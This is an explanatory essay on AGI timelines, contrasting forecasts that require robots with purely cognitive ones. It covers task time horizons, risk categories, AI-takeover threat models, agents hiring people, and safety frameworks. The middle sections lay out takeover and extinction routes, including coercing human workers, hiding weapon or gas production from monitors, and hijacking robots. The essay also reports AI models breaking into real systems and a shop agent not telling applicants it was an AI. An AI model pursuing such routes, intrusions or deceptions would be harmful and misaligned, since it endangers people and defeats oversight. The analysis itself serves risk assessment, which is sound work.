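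That is 17 years later than Metaculus's median for general AI, even though only the Metaculus definition requires a robot. The panel's definition covers nearly everything people do at desks, while the Metaculus question has four tests, one of which is assembling a model car. A broad cognitive definition can therefore be more demanding than a narrow one with a physical requirement. Jason Lee contrasts the panel with the *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so nobody will be able to say for certain whether the prediction was right.

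The panel may also have been too cautious. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated progress even more than experts did. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Eighteen months is a short test for a forecast that reaches to 2050, but the panel also answered before AI proved the local smoothing conjecture in October.

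### Time horizons for software, driving and robots

Many recent forecasts rely on the 50% time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task a model would be expected to complete half the time. Task length here means how long a skilled person takes, not how long the model takes. METR pays professionals to do the tasks, has the models try them, and fits a curve showing how each model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

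*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025 and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

Those tasks are largely software work with answers that a computer can check. Models did worse when the work required judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If judgment is the last ability AI develops, it will determine the forecast date even under a cognitive-only definition, and adding a robotics requirement might not make that date any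 later.

METR has made one comparison that includes a physical skill, driving. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) estimated horizons for Tesla's self-driving software from owners' reports of how far their cars went before a person had to take over. It counted an hour of driving without a takeover as success at an hour-long task. Tesla's horizon was doubling about every 20 months, while horizons for software and reasoning tasks were doubling every two to six months. If the horizon for software tasks doubled every four months, it would grow 32-fold in the time Tesla's took to double.

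A robot that could manage one-minute tasks today would manage tasks of about eight minutes in five years if it followed Tesla's trend, and tasks of more than 500 hours if it followed the software trend. The choice of trend affects the forecast far more than the starting point does, and neither trend was measured on robots.

Tesla's trend may not even represent self-driving cars. Drivers probably use the software most in conditions they trust it to handle, and METR thinks that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is far ahead of Tesla but doesn't publish the data needed to measure its trend. METR also examined RLBench, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, using the length of recorded demonstrations as the time a human would need. METR mentions driving in its conclusions but not RLBench. Playground's index is the closest thing to a current trend for robots, but it tracks a model's odds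 of beating a rival, not the length of tasks it can complete, so a doubling of those odds can't be equated with a doubling of METR's horizon.

A 27-hour time horizon on software tasks doesn't imply that a robot could do 27 hours of physical work, or even one minute of it. The time a task takes people is a useful measure of a machine's ability only where longer tasks are also harder for the machine. This holds for METR's software tasks, but in its tests on questions about videos, longer videos were barely harder for models than short ones. Physical tasks may be more like the video questions. Lighting a match takes a person seven seconds but is very hard for a robot, while mopping a warehouse takes a person hours and floor-cleaning machines already do it.

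The 50% success rate matters too, because a programmer can throw away a failed attempt and run the model again, but a self-driving car can't undo a crash. Suppose the car needs help once every 100 minutes on average, at random moments. Its chance of driving without help is 50% over 69 minutes and 99% over about one minute. The shorter figure is the relevant one for physical jobs that don't allow a second try.

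Horizons don't transfer reliably between kinds of computer work either. In March 2025, horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. One reason may have been poor control of the mouse, which resembles the robots' problem on a smaller scale. In a sample of 550 failures on one benchmark, more than 75% involved inaccurate clicks, often when the model's plan was correct. Poor mouse control can't be the whole explanation, though, since models also did badly on a benchmark where they could read the underlying code of web pages.

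OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026, the company's agents completed 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from data like this that benchmark time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing.

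The OpenAI figures imply a 50% horizon of around three hours, roughly a tenth of the 27 hours on METR's tasks. Part of the difference may come from who is being timed. METR measures people who are new to a task, and says its two-hour tasks are what a new hire or a contractor could do in two hours. OpenAI's estimates probably assume someone who already knows the company's systems and would work faster. But even if this explains half the gap, the horizon on METR's software tasks still doesn't carry over to OpenAI's software tasks, so a forecaster shouldn't assume it carries over to nursing.

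### What Patel and Erdil are dating

In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave dates ten years apart, but for different milestones. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks this would speed up progress so much that by 2030 AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

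Both could be right. AI might outdo every expert in 2030 while people are still laying bricks in 2039, because robots are scarce or the last few kinds of work are hard to automate. Patel's phrase "every field" is also ambiguous. Surgery is a field with experts, and if Patel means that AI will operate on patients by 2030, the forecast requires excellent robots. But the argument for the forecast is about automating AI research, which suggests that Patel mainly means cognitive skill.

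Erdil and Patel probably also disagree about cognitive AI. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who debated Erdil, puts the chance above 50%, which is a real disagreement because both gave odds on the same event by the same deadline. Erdil's 20% doesn't strictly contradict Patel's view that such AI is likely by 2030, because Patel's deadline is a little later. But to agree with Patel, Erdil would have to assign a lot of probability to the extra year or two.

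Erdil's later date doesn't seem to come from pessimism about robots either. Erdil expects that within a year AI will control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. The two forecasts are compatible because full automation depends on the hardest job, and folding laundry is an easy one. But they mean that the ten years between Patel's date and Erdil's are not an estimate of how far robots lag behind.

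*Quickly, There's No Time* lists several other events that people mean by "timelines", including AI taking over AI research, some effect on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer matter. It also reports new forecasts from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. The group's members expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Neither event requires a robot. Patel, though optimistic about 2030, says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that it is "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work, because it lacks basic learning abilities.

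| Forecast | Event | Physical work? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | No | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | Weakly general AI | No | 2028 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI equals the best experts in every field | Unclear | By 2030 |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | General AI | One model car | 2033 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Yes, on the usual meaning | 2040 |
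| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every task | Yes | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI beats top experts at 90% of non-physical work | No | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | Yes | 2116 |

A definition that leaves out physical work can still produce a late date. The AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel both considered only non-physical work, yet the panel's date is more than 20 years later. Their definitions can't explain the gap, because the panel's is easier to meet. It requires AI to do 90% of non-physical work instead of all white-collar work, and it allows AI to cost five times as much as a person. The panel answered six months earlier, before much of this year's progress, but most of the gap must reflect different beliefs about how fast AI will learn to do desk work.

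## Which risks need robots and which do not

A definition that requires physical abilities usually gives a later arrival date than one that requires only cognitive abilities, but some of the harms people fear from advanced AI could come before the later date because they don't require robots.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders divide the ways AI might threaten humanity's existence into two classes. The first is a single exceptional act that people generally couldn't manage, such as designing a virus or tiny robots that kill everyone. The AI would have to do this only once, so cost doesn't matter. It also wouldn't need a wide range of skills, since designing a virus doesn't require knowing how to drive a truck. The second is ordinary work done in bulk, where the danger comes from AI taking over a large share of what people do. The AI would have to be deployed at scale, so its running cost and the number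 of jobs it can do both matter.

The 0.4% estimate for 2043 covers only AI that does ordinary work on a large scale, so it isn't a reason to feel reassured about AI in general. A system far too expensive to replace a cashier might still be able to design a dangerous virus.

Some feared harms don't fit either class. For example, experts already know how to make certain biological weapons, and some people worry that AI would enable non-experts to make them. Making such a weapon is within human ability and doesn't have to be done in bulk.

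The table sorts nine risks by the physical work they involve. "Robots" here includes any machine that does physical work in place of people.

| Risk | Physical work involved | Needs robots? | Needs wide deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | None | No | No |
| Help with biological weapons | Laboratory work, which a person can do | No | No |
| Persuasion and fraud | None, or errands that people can run | No | Only for mass campaigns |
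| Loss of desk jobs | None | No | Yes |
| Loss of all jobs | Nearly all of it | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons | Moving and attacking | Yes, but narrow ones | Not for a single attack |
| Hijacking of civilian robots | Whatever the robots can do | Yes | Yes, of the robots |
| AI takeover with people still doing physical work | Running power plants, factories and mines | No | Not necessarily |
| Human extinction caused by AI that survives it | All the work that keeps AI running | Yes | Yes |

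Cyberattack is the risk that most clearly doesn't need robots, because it has already happened without them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during tests. A cyberattack can also do physical damage if the computers it reaches control the victim's machinery, such as the pumps in a water supply.

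Biological weapons are harder to classify, since somebody has to grow the organism and release it. If a person does this with advice from an AI system, the system needs no body. The person's lack of laboratory skill may still be an obstacle, and advice can only partly make up for it. An AI acting without a human accomplice would need an automated laboratory or would have to trick people into doing the work.

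Autonomous weapons need bodies but not general physical skill. A drone can find and attack a target without hands, though it would fail the coffee test. Such weapons could therefore become common long before any system qualifies as physical AGI.

AI would need enormous numbers of robots to replace all workers, but it could replace desk workers without any. Losing desk jobs could hurt manual workers too. If millions of former office workers looked for jobs in construction, cooking and care, they would compete with the people already doing those jobs and might push down wages.

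### Other people's robots

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, RAND, 2025) describes a danger that depends on robots being common. Many robots of the same type may share a security flaw, so an attacker who found it could send malicious instructions to all of them.

In one worst-case scenario, robots, drones and driverless vehicles carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks near the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Other vehicles block the highways so emergency services can't get through. The attack would directly endanger about a million people and disrupt a third of US container shipping. If robots had taken over much of the repair work by then, there might also be too few trained people to fix the damage.

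The attacker in this scenario doesn't have to build robots. People buy them for deliveries or housework, and Vermeer and colleagues warn that millions of them could be "a software update away" from serving an adversary. They define AGI by intellectual tasks alone, so they see the danger as coming from combining a cognitive AGI with robots that people bought for other reasons. Among other measures, they recommend favoring specialized robots over general-purpose ones, which makes sense because a hijacker can do less with a robotic lawn mower than with a humanoid.

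### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra proposed replacing AGI as a milestone with self-sufficient AI, which could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She made the proposal in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits, because she thought "AGI" had become too vague to be worth arguing about.

This standard is very demanding. The systems would have to maintain the power grid and the buildings that house their chips. At first they might make room for more copies of themselves by writing more efficient software, but eventually they would need more chips. That could mean mining quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips and building power plants to run them. In the longer term, they would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran short and prepare for disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

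Cotra is interested in whether AI could take over the world. She argues that AI would have to be self-sufficient before it killed everyone, because otherwise the power would fail and it would stop running. This holds for an AI that wants to survive and foresees what would happen. An AI that didn't care about its own survival, made a mistake or obeyed a person who wanted everyone dead could still kill everyone before it was self-sufficient.

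A second argument for the same conclusion applies even to an AI that doesn't care what happens to it. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes a RAND team's study of whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. The team concluded that people are so numerous and spread out that some would survive even if AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. A disease would have to kill 99.99995% of eight billion people to leave only four thousand.

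The team thought somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected. But some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to reach them after society had begun to collapse and keep working without human support for long enough to finish. Vermeer lists the ability to operate without human support as one of four requirements for extinction. The others are the goal of causing extinction, control of the physical systems involved, and the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what is going on.

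Self-sufficiency seems least necessary for the climate scenario. The team calculated that a few hundred megatons of certain industrial gases, much more potent than carbon dioxide, would make all of Earth uninhabitable. Human workers could make them in ordinary chemical plants, and the gases would last for hundreds or thousands of years, so most of the deaths could follow without further action. The difficulty would be hiding production on that scale from international monitors and everyone who worked at the plants.

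### Takeover without self-sufficiency

Taking over the world would be easier for AI than killing everyone in it. Cotra thinks AI could plausibly gain lasting control while people still did important physical work. Human rulers have always depended on other people to grow their food and maintain their roads, and most stayed in power anyway.

A takeover needn't involve mass killing, because conquerors can usually win without killing much of the population. In May 1940 the Dutch army surrendered after German bombers destroyed the center of Rotterdam, killing about 1,150 people in a country of nine million. But Germany had bombers and an army in the Netherlands, so the example doesn't show that a takeover could succeed without physical force. An AI without robots would have to get people to fight for it through persuasion, payment or threats, or find a threat that required no soldiers, such as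 shutting down a country's electricity.

An AI could also take control first and become self-sufficient later. It might manipulate or coerce people into building the infrastructure it needed, perhaps in secret, as happens in the AI 2027 scenario. Cotra therefore warns against waiting for obviously self-sufficient AI before putting safeguards in place.

### Why deployment counts

Self-sufficiency depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. Suppose an AI could operate every robot needed to run power plants, but people still ran the plants and the plants had few robots. If the people died, the AI might not be able to build enough robots before the grid failed. The same AI would be self-sufficient if those robots were already at work.

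Cotra considers this an advantage of the definition. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to automate as soon as they can, because that would make production faster and cheaper. She thinks regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by a couple of years at most. Someone who expects a twenty-year delay disagrees with her forecast, not only with her definition.

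Cotra forecast that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten, by early 2036. In a later debate with her, Timothy B. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10% or 20% chance that it would never happen. Much of the disagreement comes from his doubts about robot hands, repair costs and unwritten factory know-how.

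Cotra's forecast depends only partly on humanoid robots. She can also imagine superintelligent systems directing people and robots in laboratories to make tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that a smart enough AI would probably find a route like this, but thinks it might take decades. If this route were faster than building humanoids, slow progress in humanoid robots would offer little reassurance.

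### How many people would an AI still need?

Before AI becomes fully self-sufficient, it could reach a weaker milestone, in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly what an AI tells them. The AI would supply the expertise, so the people wouldn't have to be trained chip engineers or electricians. Lee expects this to become technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can at a reasonable cost. He doesn't think people would accept it, or at least hopes they wouldn't.

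Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people an AI would still need alongside its robots. Cotra suggested that millions of robots might do nearly all the work, with only thousands of people doing the rest. Lee thought it would need far more people, perhaps tens of millions, because the remaining jobs are spread around the world. If a machine in a Chilean mine can do 99% of a job, somebody still has to be at that mine for the other 1%. He added that if a thousand bodies were enough, the AI could use unreliable robots and keep repairing them.

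Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. The number of workers an AI needs affects what sort of takeover is possible. An AI that needed tens of millions would more or less have to govern them, and a general strike could defeat it. An AI that needed a thousand could perhaps rely on willing supporters or people it had coerced.

### People as an AI's hands

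AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, have already hired people. The best-documented cases come from Andon Labs, a startup in San Francisco that tests how AI behaves when it has real money to spend.

In 2026 Andon Labs put an agent called Luna, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, in charge of a gift shop. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna got $100,000, a company card, internet access and instructions to open a store and make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices, commissioned a mural, interviewed job applicants by phone and monitored the shop through security cameras. Luna didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI, explaining that telling them might deter good candidates.

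People did more than the physical work. According to SFist (2026), the founders signed the lease and helped with permits. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs, not Luna, formally employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay. Co-founder Lukas Petersson gives the AI too much credit when he describes the company's AI-run businesses as having no human "decision-makers". When one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, Luna forgot the attendance policy it had written. Andon Labs staff told it to look up the policy and reconsider whether the employee was a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and the staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

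Other mistakes were less serious. Luna tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan for the storefront. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them up for sale. In June two visitors tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline, but the employee on duty wasn't authorized to take their money. The visitors spent about two weeks arranging the purchase by email, and the mugs arrived broken. By the time of the dismissal, the shop had made sales but no profit.

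A second agent, Mona, which used Google's Gemini, ran a café in Stockholm. The New Indian Express' *The barista is human* reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained a food permit, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. It texted the baristas instructions, often outside their working hours. Within weeks of opening in mid-April, the café had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, though much of the money had gone on setup.

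Mona also ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that an Andon Labs staff member thinks Mona no longer had a record of what it had already bought, because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and the older orders had dropped out.

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents post tasks for strangers to do. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers the 303 tasks that were publicly listed on one day that month. Software had posted 99 of them, although a person could have been directing the software. The tasks had attracted 50,953 applications, and the median pay was $25, so willing people were easy to find. But requesters had marked only 37 tasks as completed, and 35 of those listed no hired worker.

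Some of the tasks involved account fraud, impersonation or reconnaissance. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote a few simple screening rules that caught every task they had classed as abusive, but the site had no such rules. The two saw clear evidence of people using the site for abuse, but only suggestive evidence of AI agents acting on their own.

By May the site had more tasks but hadn't obviously become a labor market run by AI. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 tasks and found that 48.5% required physical action and that requesters had canceled just over half. Only 72 were labeled as coming from an agent or bot. These labels may be unreliable, since in February all 99 tasks posted by software were labeled "human". Two rival sites were almost empty.

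The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents* describes how Reece Rogers, a reporter at *WIRED*, tried working for AI agents. At first, no agent contacted Rogers, even at a rate of $5 an hour. One then offered $110 for delivering flowers and marketing material to Anthropic, and sent ten messages in 24 hours when Rogers hesitated. After two days, Rogers had earned nothing.

To employ people legally, an AI agent also needs a company or a person to act for it. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system recognizes an AI as a person. This would matter to a business that has to sign leases and pay taxes, though it may not matter to criminals.

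These cases show that AI can recruit people and get them to do simple, legal work, at least with a company's support. None shows an AI directing skilled physical work, let alone a dangerous project that it has to keep secret. But the failures don't show that AI can't do these things. Most came from poor memory and judgment, which developers can improve without building robots, and newer models are already more capable than the ones that ran the shop and the café.

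### Can a system that can't move direct people who can?

Directing physical work might require some of the same understanding as doing it. A system that can't control an arm may also be bad at judging whether a part will fit or what will happen when someone pulls a lever. If so, having people do the physical work for it wouldn't help much, because its instructions would often be wrong.

The Stockholm café is some evidence for this. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven. The staff had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also applied for a permit for outdoor tables with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the sketch back. פוהורילס (2026), in *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*, also singles out trouble with the physical world as a weakness of such experiments.

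These mistakes have little to do with motor skill. A person who had never seen the street would also have drawn a bad sketch, and a photograph would have helped Mona more than a robot arm. The advice about eggs came from a gap in ordinary knowledge, which people often fill by reading or being told.

Directing work also requires less precision than doing it. A supervisor can tell a worker to tighten a bolt until it stops turning, without calculating the force in each finger, because the worker feels the resistance and corrects the movement. Du and colleagues found with GPT-6 Astra that a model controlling a robot can nearly always name the right object and next step and still fumble the grasp. A person taking the model's instructions through an earpiece would do the grasping.

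This reply is strongest for work that the person mostly knows how to do or can retry. It is weaker for an unfamiliar machine, where the AI must tell from a camera image whether something is slightly loose or too hot. The AI and its helpers might also lack the unwritten know-how that Lee worries about in chip factories, but motor skill alone wouldn't supply it.

### What triggers the thresholds in frameworks and laws

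Several AI companies publish frontier safety frameworks, which describe what abilities would make a model dangerous and how the company would respond. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model reaches the "High" level in an area if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and the "Critical" level if it could open up new ones.

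None of the three areas is robotics, and a model can reach either level without being able to control a robot. The framework comes close to a physical test only in biology, where a model can count as Critical if, once someone connects it to tools and equipment, it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. But a model can also count as Critical if it could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, so a model that only gives advice can reach the same level.

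OpenAI is also still studying other abilities, such as a model's ability to work autonomously for long periods or copy itself to other computers. It handles persuasion separately, through rules on how its models should behave and how customers may use them. Google DeepMind instead added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which also needs no body, to the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

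Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI also began rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds largely set in 2023.

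GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that company frameworks like these served as a foundation for laws including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The laws don't require physical ability either:

- The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". It presumes that such a model poses a systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations.
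- SB 53 applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an AI without meaningful human oversight, or an AI that evades control.
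- The RAISE Act also uses training computation to decide which models it covers.

The laws include physical action as one way AI might cause harm, but do not require it for their rules to apply. The EU AI Act defines an AI system as one whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments", so either kind is enough. Its preamble lists the capacity to control physical systems as one possible source of systemic risk. SB 53 covers conduct that would be murder or assault if a person did it, which could include an attack by a robot.

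### What waiting for a physical requirement would miss

A government that waited to regulate AI until it met a definition of AGI that included physical work could act too late for risks that don't need robots. For example, the Metaculus question about general AI requires a robot to assemble a model Ferrari, and the median forecast in June 2026 was that this question's criteria would be met in 2033. By then, AI could have spent years breaking into computers, helping amateurs with weapons and replacing office workers. An AI that took over with the help of human workers might never need to meet the definition.

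Waiting for cognitive AGI would be a mistake for some of the same reasons. A model can be dangerous in one area without matching people in all the others, and OpenAI's warning about Astra concerned only cybersecurity. Company frameworks avoid this problem by testing for particular abilities, so they also don't need an agreed definition of AGI.

However, tests of a model wouldn't show how many robots an attacker could hijack, or how close AI was to surviving without people. Cotra would like researchers to map the whole process of producing and powering AI, count how many people it still needs, and track that number over time. If specialized machines reduced it from tens of millions to a few thousand, the danger of a takeover would rise sharply, even if none of those machines could do an everyday task such as making coffee.
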